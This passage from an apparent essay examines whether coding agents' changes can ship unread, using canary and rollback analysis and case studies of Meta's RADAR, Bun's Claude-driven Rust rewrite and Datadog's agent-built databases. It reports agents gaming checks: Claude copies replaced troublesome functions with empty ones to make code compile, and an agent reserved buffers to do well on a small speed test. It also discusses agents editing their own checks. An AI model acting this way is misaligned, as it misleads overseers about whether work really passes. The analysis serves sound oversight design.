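Teams also need to control who can start a release. By default, anyone who could edit a GitHub project could also start its automated workflows. *GitHub Separates Who Writes Code From Who Runs Your CI* (Smith, 2026) reports that administrators have been able to separate these permissions since September 2026. For example, they can let everyone run the tests but let only a named group run the file that deploys the product. This doesn't control who edits that file, so teams also need the approval rule.

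Permissions can't protect a measurement that the new code produces about itself. If the checkout code counts its own errors, the agent can change the count while editing that code. It is safer to take the measurement from the software that passes requests to the checkout, or from the payment company's record of completed orders.

**Planted faults** show whether a check can detect anything. The healthcare operator, who said "I don't trust a test just because it passes," recreated past failures to see whether her tests caught them. The shop could put "items + 2" back into the discount function on a private copy and see whether replay reports it. It could also switch off an audit and see whether anyone gets an alarm.

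Even if a check catches all of 20 planted faults, the team can be 95% confident only that it misses fewer than about 14% of similar faults. Real faults may also be less obvious than planted ones. In Sion and April's experiment, the first copy's tests caught about 95% of small, automatically generated faults but missed at least three of the 46 more realistic faults in every run.

**Having a person read the checks** is the best defence against a shared misunderstanding, because that person may know what the customer was promised. Anyone at the shop who knows the offer can see that a member who buys five items should get $10 off, without reading the function that calculates the discount. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) found that giving models a written description of the intended behaviour improved their tests, but that people still needed to check the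 expected results. The description can also be wrong, and *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) concludes that writing a correct one still needs a human.

Sion and April propose that, before the agent writes any code, a person approve a list of guarantees and the evidence required for each. One of their examples is that no user's request ever returns another user's document. The list grows with the number of requirements rather than the amount of code, so a person might be able to keep up with it. They did not test this part of the proposal. In their experiment, agents that worked from the specification alone raised at least one open question in 91% of runs, and many such questions need an answer from someone who knows the product. But none of the agents asked whether an administrator may read everyone's documents.

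A person who reads only the checks can also miss a danger that none of them covers. For example, someone who reads a complete and correct list of discount rules won't learn from it that the agent has added a line that logs customers' addresses.

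## Harm before detection, and what rollback cannot undo

Any fault that the earlier checks miss will reach users. Premise 3 accepts this because the harm before detection is supposed to be small and the team can undo it. A team can estimate the size of the harm with a multiplication:

expected harm = request rate × exposure × time to detect and roll back × chance of failure per request × harm per failure

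Exposure is the share of requests that the new version serves. Suppose an agent changes the shop's refund service, which handles 1,000 requests a second, and the team needs ten minutes to notice a failure and roll back. At 1% exposure, the new version handles 1,000 × 0.01 × 600 = 6,000 requests in that time. If the change causes one in 100 of them to fail, 60 requests fail.

The harm depends on what a failure does. Suppose a page that doesn't load wastes a few seconds of the customer's time, worth about 10 cents, while a wrong payment costs the shop $100.

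| | Failed page load | Wrong payment |
|---|---|---|
| 1% exposure for ten minutes | $6 | $6,000 |
| 100% exposure for ten minutes | $600 | $600,000 |
| 1% exposure for a day | $864 | $864,000 |

The canary prevents 99% of the harm in both cases if the team responds in ten minutes. But the canary counts an error when a page fails to load, whereas a wrong payment looks like a successful refund, so the shop might not discover it until it checks its accounts the next day. By then, the new version would have passed a three-hour canary and be serving everyone, so the loss would be much greater than $864,000.

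Even an obvious failure can take longer than ten minutes to reverse. In December 2025, an outage at Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, affected customers who accounted for about 28% of its web traffic (Cloudflare, 2025). Automated alerts led the company to declare an incident within three minutes, but it didn't reverse the change that caused the outage until 24 minutes after the outage began.

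The formula also covers only one bad release. If agents make 40 changes a day and 2% of them each cause a $6,000 loss, the shop loses $4,800 a day, or about $1.75 million a year. The same number of failed page loads would cost about $1,750 a year.

### What rollback leaves behind

A rollback determines which code handles the next request. It doesn't reverse what the new version has already done.

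| Effect of the fault | After a rollback |
|---|---|
| A page fails to load | The customer tries again and it works |
| The shop sends money or an email by mistake | The shop can only ask for the money back or send a correction |
| A customer sees another person's data | The customer still knows it |
| The program deletes or corrupts records | The records stay wrong until someone restores them |
| The program changes the structure of the database | The old version may be unable to read it |
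| An update stops a device from starting | The device may be unable to receive the old version |

Damaged records are especially hard to recover because a team may not notice the damage for a long time. Google's chapter *Data Integrity* describes a study of 19 data recoveries at the company. The hardest involved gradual corruption or deletion that engineers discovered weeks or months after releasing the bug that caused it.

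In February 2012, Google Music began using a rewritten program to remove songs that users had deleted. Its first run removed information about the songs, and nothing seemed wrong, so Google let a second stage remove the audio. A month later, a user reported that songs were being skipped. Engineers found that the program had wrongly removed about 600,000 audio references, affecting 21,000 users.

Stopping the program prevented further deletions, but Google had to fetch more than 5,000 backup tapes by truck to recover 436,223 tracks. The other 161,000 or so had never reached the tapes. Most were shop-bought or promotional tracks that Google could replace from its store, and it had users' devices upload the rest again.

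### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the US stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after its software traded by mistake for about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) explains how this happened in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight had a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. To prepare for a new trading scheme at the New York Stock Exchange, Knight replaced a function it had stopped using in 2003 with new code that reused the flag that had turned on the old function. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the program's eight servers, so when orders with that flag arrived there, the old function ran.

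The old function originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when an order was complete. Knight had moved that counter in 2005 without retesting the function, so it now kept sending orders indefinitely. While processing 212 customer orders, it made more than four million trades.

Knight had installed the new code in stages over several days, but the trading scheme didn't begin until 1 August, so the code probably had no suitable orders to process before then. Google Cloud's staged release similarly never ran its faulty quota check. Before the market opened on 1 August, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning the old function, but nobody acted on them because Knight hadn't designed them as alerts.

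The losses averaged about $10 million a minute, so even a ten-minute response might have cost $100 million. Knight tried to stop them by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly. Incoming orders still carried the flag, which triggered the faulty function in the old code on those servers, so the attempted rollback spread the problem. Removing code also couldn't cancel completed trades, which had left Knight with billions of dollars in unwanted positions.

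The SEC thinks a second person checking the installation could have caught the missed server. A team could keep this kind of release check even if it stopped reading code.

### CrowdStrike

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, security software that runs deep inside Windows. According to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company sent out an update at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 that crashed computers, and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices.

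CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crashes to one part of Falcon expecting 21 values when another part supplied only 20. CrowdStrike's tests and earlier updates accepted anything as the 21st value, so Falcon never tried to read it. The July update was the first to require a particular value there, so Falcon tried to read past the end of the list and Windows crashed.

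CrowdStrike already released Falcon's program code in stages, starting with its own staff, and let customers stay one or two versions behind. But it treated this kind of update as configuration data and released it without staging. A first stage covering 1% of the affected computers would have limited the damage to about 85,000 machines, if CrowdStrike had noticed they had stopped reporting.

Withdrawing the faulty CrowdStrike update protected computers that hadn't received it, but couldn't repair those that had already crashed. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) report in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* that someone needed direct access to each crashed computer to fix it. Using internet scans, they found disruption at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals they checked. The disrupted services included 239 that patients or their carers relied on, such as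 systems for viewing medical images and monitoring fetuses. The internet scans could show that a service was unavailable, but not whether a patient came to harm.

CrowdStrike has since begun releasing these updates in stages and given customers more control over when they receive them. It also added an automatic check that compares the number of values when it builds the program. This check would have caught the mismatch before release, without a canary or a human reviewer.

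Neither the SEC nor CrowdStrike attributes its incident to AI-written code. Both incidents involved ordinary mistakes that a coding agent could also make.

### Making more of the harm reversible

A rollback can cause harm if the old version misreads data that the new version saved. Suppose the refund service stores $12.50 as "12.50", and an agent changes it to store the amount in cents, as "1250". If the team rolls back after the new version has saved some refunds, the old version could read "1250" as $1,250 and send the customer 100 times too much. Teams can design some changes so that a rollback is safe.

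AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* recommends making this kind of change in two phases. For the refund service, it would work like this:

1. The team releases a version that can read both formats but still writes dollars. Each new record states which format it uses.
2. Engineers confirm that every server has this version, then wait, usually for a few days, to make sure they won't need to undo it.
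3. The team releases a version that writes cents.

If the last version fails, the team can return to the version that reads both formats, but it can't safely return to the original without first converting the new records back to dollars.

AWS also rehearses the rollback on a test system, partly because incompatibilities can be hard to find by reading code. Engineers install the new version on half the servers, then on all of them, and then reverse the process while simulated traffic continues. In AWS's example, a programmer changes one number so that servers send a signal every ten seconds, instead of every five, to show they are working. Servers running the old version are set to receive a signal within five seconds, so they close the connection. Running both versions together is probably a better check for this problem than reading the change.

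The rehearsal must include every version that is still in use. In *Lessons Learned from Two Decades of Site Reliability Engineering*, Walcer, Guliani and colleagues describe a Google payments outage in March 2022. Engineers had removed every use of a database field from the code before deleting the field. But one part of the live system was still running an older release that needed the field, so customers couldn't complete payments.

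Delayed deletion gives a team time to notice a mistake. The program hides a record immediately but destroys it only after a set period, commonly 15 to 60 days according to Google. The delay helps less when a program overwrites a correct value, and privacy rules may limit how long a company can keep data that a user has deleted. Google reports that its most devastating sudden deletions came from developers working on deletion code without knowing the existing system well. A coding agent may also lack that knowledge, so it is safer to build the delay into the storage system, where the agent's changes can't bypass it.

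AWS notes that a team can turn off a feature flag instead of rolling back the whole release, but off switches can have faults too. Cloudflare's December outage began when engineers used one to turn off an internal testing tool. They had used the switch safely before, but never on that type of rule, where it triggered a bug that had existed for years. The setting reached the entire network within seconds. Cloudflare's *Code Orange Fail Small complete* describes a system the company has since built to release such settings gradually and reverse them automatically when monitoring detects a problem.

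Limits on transactions can contain damage even when nobody has noticed the fault. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions accumulated, but it hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop trading. An automatic stop could have halted the orders when the positions were a tiny fraction of their final size.

The shop's payment system could refuse any refund that would bring the total refunded on an order above what the customer paid. It could also hold the canary's refunds for an hour before sending the money, which would make a wrong payment almost as easy to undo as a failed page. The delay helps only if something checks the amounts during that hour. Nothing can undo a customer seeing somebody else's private data, so the team has to prevent that kind of failure before release.

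### Users who find the faults

Customers in a canary release help test the new version, usually without knowing it. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) argues that introducing a new technology amounts to an experiment on society. It favours introducing the technology gradually, while monitoring the effects and learning from them, which is also the reasoning behind a canary release.

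He doesn't think such experiments always need each person's informed consent, because it can be impossible to identify everyone at risk, and nobody can fully describe a risk that is still unknown. He proposes judging such experiments by broader principles from medical ethics, including avoiding harm, respecting people's autonomy and treating them justly.

Van de Poel writes about technologies with little operating history, so his argument doesn't apply directly to every change to a checkout page. But his principles suggest some reasonable rules for canaries. The shop could choose customers at random instead of always testing on the same country or on people who pay least, and it could compensate anyone who loses money. Volunteers could try the riskier changes first. Even then, a change may harm people who never agreed to it, such as the patients of hospitals that chose to install CrowdStrike's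 software.

Every release exposes users to faults, and a canary exposes fewer users than a full release. This is a good argument for using a canary but a weaker one for dropping human review, because a team can do both. Suppose reviewers would remove 20 of every 100 equally harmful faults before the canary starts. Without review, users in the canary face 100 faults instead of 80, so the expected harm is 25% higher at any given level of exposure.

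The reply also fails for small groups with unusual needs. Suppose one customer in 1,000 uses a screen reader, software that reads pages aloud to blind people, and a change makes the refund form unusable with it. Those customers never submit the form, so the refund service records no errors, and the number of completed refunds falls by only about 0.1%. The canary passes and the shop releases the change to everyone, so the canary has only delayed the harm to most screen reader users by a few hours.

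In safety-critical services, even a few failures may be too many. In September 2025, a firewall upgrade at the Australian phone company Optus blocked emergency calls for some customers, and 455 of 605 emergency calls failed over about 14 hours, according to AAP's *Mistakes gaps during deadly Optus triple zero outage*. Ordinary calls took another route, according to the official review quoted in Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025). iTnews' *Optus firewall upgrade behind 13-hour Triple Zero outage* reports that, two days after the outage, the chief executive said the company's measurements had shown nothing abnormal after the upgrade, but that it didn't specifically monitor emergency calls. The review later found that Optus and its contractor Nokia had put early alerts at a network operations centre down to the upgrade work, AAP reports.

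Five customers told an Optus call centre that their emergency calls weren't working, but staff didn't pass the warnings on promptly. Faster detection would have helped a lot, though at the average rate about five emergency calls would still have failed in the first ten minutes. Test calls through the upgraded equipment could have revealed the problem before any real emergency calls failed.

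## What happened where teams stopped reading every line

Meta, the open-source project Bun and the monitoring company Datadog have each accepted large amounts of code that no person read line by line. Insiders wrote all three accounts, describing which checks replaced the reading and some of what went wrong. None of the organisations ran a controlled trial comparing those checks with human review.

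### RADAR at Meta

Meta's system for approving low-risk changes automatically is RADAR, short for Risk Aware Diff Auto Review. Many of the AI-written changes it handles come from another Meta tool, which uses a language model for chores such as deleting unused code. Engineers give that tool a runbook, a reusable set of instructions for one kind of edit. According to Adams and colleagues, a change from a runbook goes through these steps:

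1. RADAR checks the runbook's record. Over the past 60 days, its changes must have caused no production incidents, and people must have rejected or reverted (undone) few of them.
2. Fixed rules exclude some code, such as open-source code and code covered by US financial-reporting law. They also exclude runbooks with words like "test" in their names, so that an agent can't alter the testing machinery unsupervised.
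3. A machine-learning model scores how likely the change is to cause a production incident. By default, only the safest 20% of changes can continue, or the safest 50% if the runbook has a strong safety record.
4. A language model reads the code and classifies each edit as safe or risky. It must find no risks and report a confidence of at least 8 out of 10.
5. Automatic validation checks must pass.
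6. RADAR waits for a set time, during which a person can still reject the change, and then merges it.

Merged changes then normally go through Meta's usual staged release, including a canary.

RADAR is stricter with changes that people write. By default, only the safest 5% qualify, and some of those still get a human review after merging. It is more lenient with edits made by a fixed script that doesn't use a language model. Engineers approve the script once, and nobody reads the individual edits.

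RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them, handling as many as 25,000 a day. Engineers reverted RADAR-reviewed changes at one third the rate of other changes, and these changes caused production incidents at one fiftieth the rate. Their median time in review or waiting for it was 35% lower than that of human-reviewed changes. Adams and colleagues also report that the median time to close a change was "over 330%" lower, but a time can't fall by more than 100%. They probably mean that human-reviewed changes took several times as long.

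### Why the ratios don't show that dropping review is safe

RADAR selects changes that are unlikely to cause incidents, so those changes should cause fewer incidents than others, whoever reviews them. In an example from Adams and colleagues, the risk score flags 10% of changes, and these include 60% of the changes that cause incidents. The flagged changes would then cause incidents at 13.5 times the rate of the rest, even if people read every change in both groups.

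The published ratio could hold even if dropping human review made low-risk changes more dangerous. Suppose low-risk changes cause one incident per 100,000 changes when people review them and two when only RADAR does, while all other changes cause 100. RADAR's changes then cause incidents at one fiftieth of the rate for other changes, even though dropping human review doubled their rate. Both published differences are statistically significant, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but significance doesn't remove the effect of selection. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta didn't assign changes to RADAR at random.

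The revert and incident ratios are also per change reviewed, and RADAR merged only 62% of those changes. If the other 38% never reached users, the ratios per merged change would be about 1/2 for reverts and 1/31 for incidents. If people reviewed and merged some of that 38%, the ratios partly measure human review.

A footnote in the paper is more relevant to whether review was needed. It appears to say that experts examined every incident and judged that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. But the paper doesn't give the number of incidents, and if there were only five, review could still catch up to 45% of similar incidents, at 95% confidence. The experts also worked at a company that had already adopted RADAR, and they considered only declared incidents, though engineers can fix many faults without declaring one.

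Meta also loosened the risk limit from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, and Adams and colleagues say safety remained stable. This is a slightly better test because it compares RADAR under the old and new limits. But other parts of the system may have changed at the same time, and the paper reports no statistical test of the difference.

These figures don't measure how often AI-written code causes incidents. RADAR handles some changes written by people, and the comparison group probably contains many AI-written changes that were too risky for RADAR. To measure that rate, Meta would have to record who or what wrote each change, follow all the changes for the same length of time, and trace each incident to its cause. Adams and colleagues warn that tracing incidents is error-prone when several changes arrive close together.

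### A trial that would answer the question

Meta could randomly send half of the changes RADAR approves to a human reviewer before release. The two groups would be alike except for the review, so a difference in their incident rates would measure the review's effect. The people who trace incidents to changes shouldn't know which group a change was in. Reviewers shouldn't know that RADAR has approved a change, or they may read it less carefully.

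Such a trial would need many changes because incidents are rare. Suppose reviewed changes cause one incident per 10,000 and unreviewed changes cause two. With the same significance level and power as in the canary calculations, each group needs about 235,500 changes. If RADAR approves 60% of 25,000 changes a day, Meta would have enough for both groups in about a month. But at five minutes per change, reading the reviewed group would take almost 20,000 hours.

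Meta could send only one change in ten to a reviewer. Reviewers would then read only about 96,000 changes, but the trial would take about two months. Their comments would also show directly which faults RADAR had missed, long before there were enough incidents to compare.

A trial this short would give little evidence about maintainability or shared knowledge. Adams and colleagues say the loss of knowledge is acceptable for now because RADAR's changes differ from those people usually review. They warn that this may no longer hold as RADAR takes on more of the changes people usually review.

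### Bun's move from Zig to Rust

Bun is a toolkit for running and building JavaScript programs, with more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator had written it mainly in Zig, a language that leaves memory management to the programmer, and memory mistakes kept causing crashes and leaks. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Anthropic's Claude to translate it into Rust, a language that prevents many such mistakes. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs Sumner, so the company benefits if the rewrite looks successful.

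Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, tried them on three files, and then had up to 64 copies of Claude translate all 1,448. One copy wrote each piece of code, and at least two others checked it for mistakes without seeing the writer's reasoning. In one case, the reviewers found code that compiled without errors but released a block of memory while another library was still using it, so the program would have released it twice.

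The copies also took shortcuts. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, they replaced some troublesome functions with empty ones. Sumner then told the reviewing copies to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it.

The most important runtime check was Bun's existing test suite. The tests are written in TypeScript and check Bun's behavior, so they work whether Bun is written in Zig or Rust. On Linux, the suite makes 1,386,826 assertions in more than 60,000 tests. After 11 days, the Rust version passed the suite on every platform, and Sumner confirmed that the tests were actually running. The merge added 1,009,272 lines.

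Sumner still checked the AI reviewers' work and read "a lot of the code" alongside the Zig original. But nobody could have read a million lines carefully in 11 days, so most of the confidence in the code had to come from the tests and the AI reviewers.

After the merge, Bun added continuous fuzzing of its parsers, the parts that interpret code and data files. By early July, the fuzzer had run them 100 billion times, which led to around 15 proposed fixes. Claude writes these fixes and people review them.

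Bun also offered the new version as a "canary" build, a preview that anyone can install. This differs from a usual canary release because volunteers aren't a random sample and there is no matching control group. A larger test began on 17 June, when Anthropic put the Rust version inside Claude Code, its coding agent. Willison (2026) confirmed this by finding Rust file names and an unreleased Bun version number in an installed copy. Claude Code's users ran the new code for about nine weeks before Bun's stable release on 20 August, and most of them hadn't chosen to test it.

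Sumner reports that Claude Code started 10% faster on Linux and that otherwise "barely anyone noticed". This suggests there were few obvious failures, but Sumner gives no crash rate for either version. *Bun 1.4* (2026), the announcement of the stable release, adds that Claude Code's typical processor use in production fell from 5.8% to 2.5%. Bun's developers attribute the drop to memory-management changes they made alongside the rewrite, so it isn't evidence about the translation.

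Prisma, an outside company that makes database tools, ran the same script on the old and new versions to reproduce a memory leak. The old version passed 900 megabytes of memory after about 96 repetitions, while the new one peaked at roughly 118 megabytes over 4,096 repetitions. A second fault, which had left database connections stuck after a restart, also disappeared in Prisma's tests.

### The regressions

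By 8 July, Bun's developers knew of 19 regressions, things that had worked in the Zig version and that the rewrite broke. They had fixed all of them. Sumner explains four:

| What went wrong in the translation | What happened to users |
|---|---|
| One line both checked a result and did necessary work. Rust removes this kind of check from release builds, so the work stopped too. | Some React pages failed to update during development |
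| The Zig code ignored a leftover byte at the end of some text. The Rust function treats it as a fatal error. | Bun crashed when it read the text |
| Claude left a temporary number in place, which cut the maximum number of stored file names from 8.4 million to 270,272. | Bun crashed on some large projects |
| The Zig code processed colour markers before inserting a package's name. The Rust code did so afterwards. | The package "oxfmt" appeared as "oxfmtr" |

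Sumner says little about how these four faults were found. Real projects reached the file-name limit, and the first fault didn't occur in debug builds, the versions that programmers use for testing. More than a million assertions had missed all four, and apparently the AI reviewers had too. The new fuzzer would probably also have missed them, because none was in the parsers that it tests.

A human reader might not have done much better on most of the 19 regressions. According to Sumner, most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently, so comparing the two versions side by side could give false reassurance. The temporary number is an exception, because anyone who read the comment beside it would have learned that it was a placeholder to be replaced later, and could have asked whether it had been.

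The crash on large projects also involved an off-by-one error that the Zig and Rust versions shared. In the Zig code, only a very large project could reach the error, but the lower limit made it reachable. The Rust program stopped instead of writing past the end of a list, which is better than silently corrupting memory but still a crash for the user.

More faults appeared after the stable release. *Bun v1.4.1* (2026), the release notes from 4 September, lists at least 15 fixes for regressions in version 1.4.0. In one regression, network requests with a time limit of four seconds or less timed out too early, and in another, a download could be cut short if the server closed the connection during an upload. The notes don't separate regressions caused by the translation from any caused by the many new features in version 1.4.0. The count of 19 is therefore a minimum for the rewrite, but we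 can't simply add 15 to it.

*Bun v1.4.2* (2026) reports that version 1.4.1 introduced new regressions, two of which the developers fixed a day later. One made Bun's build tool give two variables the same name, which usually stopped the resulting program from loading but could also let it run and calculate wrong values. The developers were still fixing problems quickly in October, when *Bun v1.4.3* (2026) listed 166 resolved issues. That number includes old problems, so it doesn't measure the quality of the Rust code.

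### What Bun's critics say

Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, objects to calling the rewrite complete after 11 days. By 27 July, Bun had gone 11 weeks without a stable release, its longest gap since 2022. In the 18 days before that date, the number of open pull requests from Bun's AI account rose from 1,277 to 2,475. The stable version arrived 14 weeks after the merge. Some of that time went into new features, but the rewrite was clearly not ready for users when it passed the tests after 11 days.

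*Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* is by Piirainen, a long-time user frustrated by repeatedly missed release dates. Piirainen counted more than 5,000 open pull requests by mid-August. In a month, the AI account had made about 15,800 commits and Sumner had made 790. Neither critic measures failures, but their figures suggest that the changes waiting for human attention were now those that followed the rewrite, rather than the rewrite itself.

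Kelley (2026), the creator of Zig, makes a different criticism in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, arguing that Bun's main problem was its code quality before the rewrite. Kelley has an obvious interest in defending Zig, but if the criticism is right, the old version was easy to improve on, and a project with better code might gain less from the same treatment.

In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely thinks other teams would need a motivated engineer who knows the code very well and an extremely robust test suite to repeat the result, which seems right. The rewrite shows that a team with both can translate a large program without reading every line and produce something that works well enough for very wide use. We don't know how many regressions a human team would have introduced, because nobody translated Bun by hand for comparison.

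### Datadog's redis-rust and Helix

Datadog used coding agents to build two whole systems, and aimed to check them well enough that engineers wouldn't need to read every change. The first, redis-rust, imitates Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory for speed. Keles, Menon and colleagues, in *Closing the verification loop*, report that a single agent produced a working version within a few hours. It compiled and passed its tests, but many details were subtly wrong, such as error messages that differed from those of Redis. The team added checks one at a time, each to cover something that the earlier ones couldn't:

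| Check | Why the team added it |
|---|---|
| A simple table that runs beside the database and compares every response | The first tests had passed code with wrong details |
| Deterministic simulation with injected breakdowns | The table couldn't test faults that depend on timing |
| Specifications in TLA+, a language for describing systems precisely | The simulation needed invariants to check |
| Kani, a tool that proves properties of Rust code within set limits | The team wanted mathematical guarantees about how copies of the data merge |
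| Maelstrom, a tool for testing distributed systems, on one, three and five machines | The earlier checks didn't cover the whole system |
| Redis's own compatibility tests | The new database had to behave like Redis |
| A shadow cluster that received the same work as a real Redis cluster | The team wanted evidence from real traffic |

In the shadow cluster, redis-rust had response times similar to those of Redis but used eight times as much memory. None of the correctness checks had tested for this. Part of the cause was 4 megabytes of buffers that the agent had reserved at startup to do well on a small speed test. The agent then made three changes that cut memory use by 87%, to roughly the same level as Redis.

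This code suited the benchmark better than it suited real use. A reviewer might have questioned the line, but would have needed to know how many buffers the database actually used. Comparing memory use under real traffic gave a clear answer. The correctness checks remained useful during later tuning, when a change the agent made to reduce processor use failed one of Maelstrom's consistency tests.

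### A storage bug found by simulation

The second system, Helix, does the job of Kafka, which stores streams of messages and passes them between programs. This time the team stated the invariants before the agents wrote any code. One required that users could read every message the system had acknowledged. Keles and colleagues estimate that this kind of specification takes two to three times the mental effort of writing the code, so reducing review this way adds work up front. However, the team can reuse an invariant on every later change, while a review covers only one.

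The simulation found a serious bug in the part of Helix that saves messages to disk:

1. Helix keeps new messages in memory until it has written them to disk.
2. The faulty code removed them from memory before the disk confirmed that it had saved them.
3. The simulation made the disk write fail at that moment.
4. Helix no longer had the messages in memory, so it never tried again, and they were lost.

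The bug has no effect on a healthy disk, so replaying normal traffic would almost never reveal it. Keles and colleagues say that a reviewer might have found it "on a good day". The agent traced the loss to the line responsible by replaying the failed run.

The team first required each component to pass 500 random simulations, then ran 10 million across all the components. The first requirement was fairly weak, because a bug that appears in one simulation in 1,000 has about a 61% chance of not appearing in 500. It is almost certain to appear in 10 million.

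People still defined the invariants, strengthened the simulation, set performance targets and approved changes to the architecture. They also chose the redesign that produced one of the biggest improvements to Helix's speed. Keles and colleagues accept that incomplete invariants could give false confidence, and propose correcting them with measurements from production. Datadog sells software for collecting such measurements, so it has a commercial interest in this advice.

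The published results all come from staging, an internal environment that resembles production. One Helix cluster handled about 10,000 messages a second there and accepted new messages in 22.2 milliseconds on average, compared with 116 for the Kafka cluster. Datadog's production needs are far larger, with thousands of Kafka clusters processing petabytes of data a day, according to Confluent's *How Datadog Runs Its Streaming Platform*. The account by Keles and colleagues doesn't report that either redis-rust or Helix has replaced a production system. It is evidence that these checks can find subtle bugs, but it doesn't show how often the finished systems would fail customers. Datadog's Unicron system went further by removing people from the process, but only for one small calculation.

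### How much canaries, replay and fuzzing contributed

None of the three organisations relied on canary releases, traffic replay and fuzzing alone:

| | RADAR | Bun | redis-rust and Helix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary release | Normally, after RADAR merges the change | Preview builds and use inside Claude Code, without a random control group | Not reported |
| Replay or shadow traffic | Not part of RADAR | Not reported | Shadow traffic for redis-rust |
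| Fuzzing or random simulation | Not part of RADAR | Fuzzing | Random simulation |
| Other main checks | Eligibility rules, a risk score and an AI reviewer | The existing test suite and AI reviewers | Specifications, proofs and compatibility tests |
| What people still did | Reviewed the riskier changes | Read much of the code and reviewed fixes from the fuzzer | Wrote the invariants and approved the architecture |

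At Meta and Bun, a language model read the code before it was merged, so these cases are better evidence for replacing human reviewers with AI than for merging code unread. StrongDM and the healthcare platform went further in removing people from code review, but neither provides a failure rate that would settle whether code can safely go unread.

The teams also chose work where correct behaviour was unusually easy to define. They could check Bun against its old version and a huge test suite, redis-rust against Redis, and Helix against Kafka's documented behaviour. Many of RADAR's changes, such as deleting unused code, should leave behaviour unchanged. An agent that builds a new feature from a two-sentence request has no such standard to meet, so these cases provide little evidence about how safely a team could release that agent's code unread.

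## Which changes still need a human reader

An ordinary team makes a wider range of changes than the ones Meta, Bun and Datadog left unread, so it needs a way to choose which of its changes a person should read. The choice depends on which faults the runtime checks would miss.

### One change with eight faults

Suppose a coding agent rewrites the shop's refund service to make it faster. Customers should get the same refunds as before, but the rewrite contains eight faults. The team has four ways to find them:

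- A canary gives the new version 1% of the traffic, or ten requests a second, for three hours, and compares error rates and response times.
- Traffic replay sends a million of yesterday's requests to the old and new versions and compares the responses.
- A fuzzer sends generated requests to a private copy of the service overnight and reports crashes.
- A colleague who knows the shop reads the whole change without hurrying.

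The ratings below are reasoning from mechanisms, not measured rates.

| Fault | Canary | Replay | Fuzzing | Human reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash on ordinary requests | Likely | Likely | Likely | Possible |
| Crash on malformed input | Unlikely | Possible | Likely | Possible |
| One-cent rounding error on 2% of orders | Unlikely | Likely | Unlikely | Possible |
| Missing permission check | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible | Possible |
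| Memory leak that takes three days to show | Unlikely | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Branch that fails only at year end | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible | Possible |
| Customer data written to logs | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Likely |
| Duplicated logic that will mislead later changes | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Likely |

A crash on ordinary requests shows up as soon as the code runs, but a person reading the code can miss it. Suppose the new code looks up the voucher used on each order and crashes if there wasn't one. The line looks sensible unless the reader thinks about orders without vouchers.

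The canary is unlikely to catch crashes caused by malformed input because such requests are rare. If one request in a million triggers the crash, the canary has about a 10% chance of receiving one in three hours, and a single extra error wouldn't stand out. Replay has about a 63% chance of including one, and would report a difference if the old version handled the request properly. The fuzzer doesn't depend on such requests appearing in real traffic, because it generates malformed input all night.

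Replay does best on the rounding error. With 2% of orders affected, replaying 149 refunds gives a 95% chance of at least one mismatch. The error causes no failures in the canary, and even if the team compared average refunds, it would move the average by only a fiftieth of a cent. If refunds typically vary by about $40, detecting that difference would take about 630 billion refunds in each group, or 2,000 years at ten a second. The fuzzer would trigger the error constantly but report nothing, because a refund that is off by a cent doesn't crash the program.

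Suppose a change omits a permission check, so any customer can open another customer's refund. Normal production traffic is unlikely to expose the bug because honest customers don't try to open other people's refunds. A fuzzer can find it only if it has two test accounts and a rule for who may see each refund. A human reviewer doesn't need that setup, but can easily overlook missing code.

The leak appears long after the canary ends. Replay has a better chance of catching it because it can send requests faster than customers do. If the leak grows with each request, replaying the recorded traffic at 20 times its normal speed would cause the crash in under four hours. Fuzzing can also speed up the leak, unless the fuzzer keeps restarting the service.

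Replaying yesterday's traffic won't execute the shop's year-end code, and neither will a canary release in June. Fuzzing could reach it if the date is part of the request or the team controls the service's clock. A human reader would see that the code compares the date with 31 December, but might not know what the shop's accountants need to happen then.

Human review works best on the two faults that don't affect what customers see, which are logging personal data and duplicating code. A reader can spot a line that logs a customer's address, though less easily if the line logs the whole order. Copied code is also easy to spot if the reader sees both copies. But software can catch some of these faults too. Martin (2026), in *Human PR Review Is Next*, describes building a tool that blocks duplicated code and other mistakes common in agents' work.

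Together, the runtime checks are likely to find three of the eight faults, and the reader is likely to find two others. None of the four methods is likely to find the missing permission check, the leak or the year-end failure. A targeted test would probably find each of these, but somebody would have to anticipate the fault to write the test.

### Four questions for sorting changes

The gaps in the table suggest three questions to ask about a change before release, and an agent's ability to influence its own checks adds another:

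1. Is there a trustworthy oracle? Replay could catch the rounding error because the old version gave the right amounts. No check had a rule about what belonged in the logs.
2. Will real use exercise the change soon? The team will have stopped watching by the time the year-end branch runs.
3. Can the team undo the change's effects? A rollback restores a crashed page, but it can't make a stranger forget a customer's address.
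4. Could the author alter the check? If the agent can edit the list of fields that replay ignores, a clean replay proves little.

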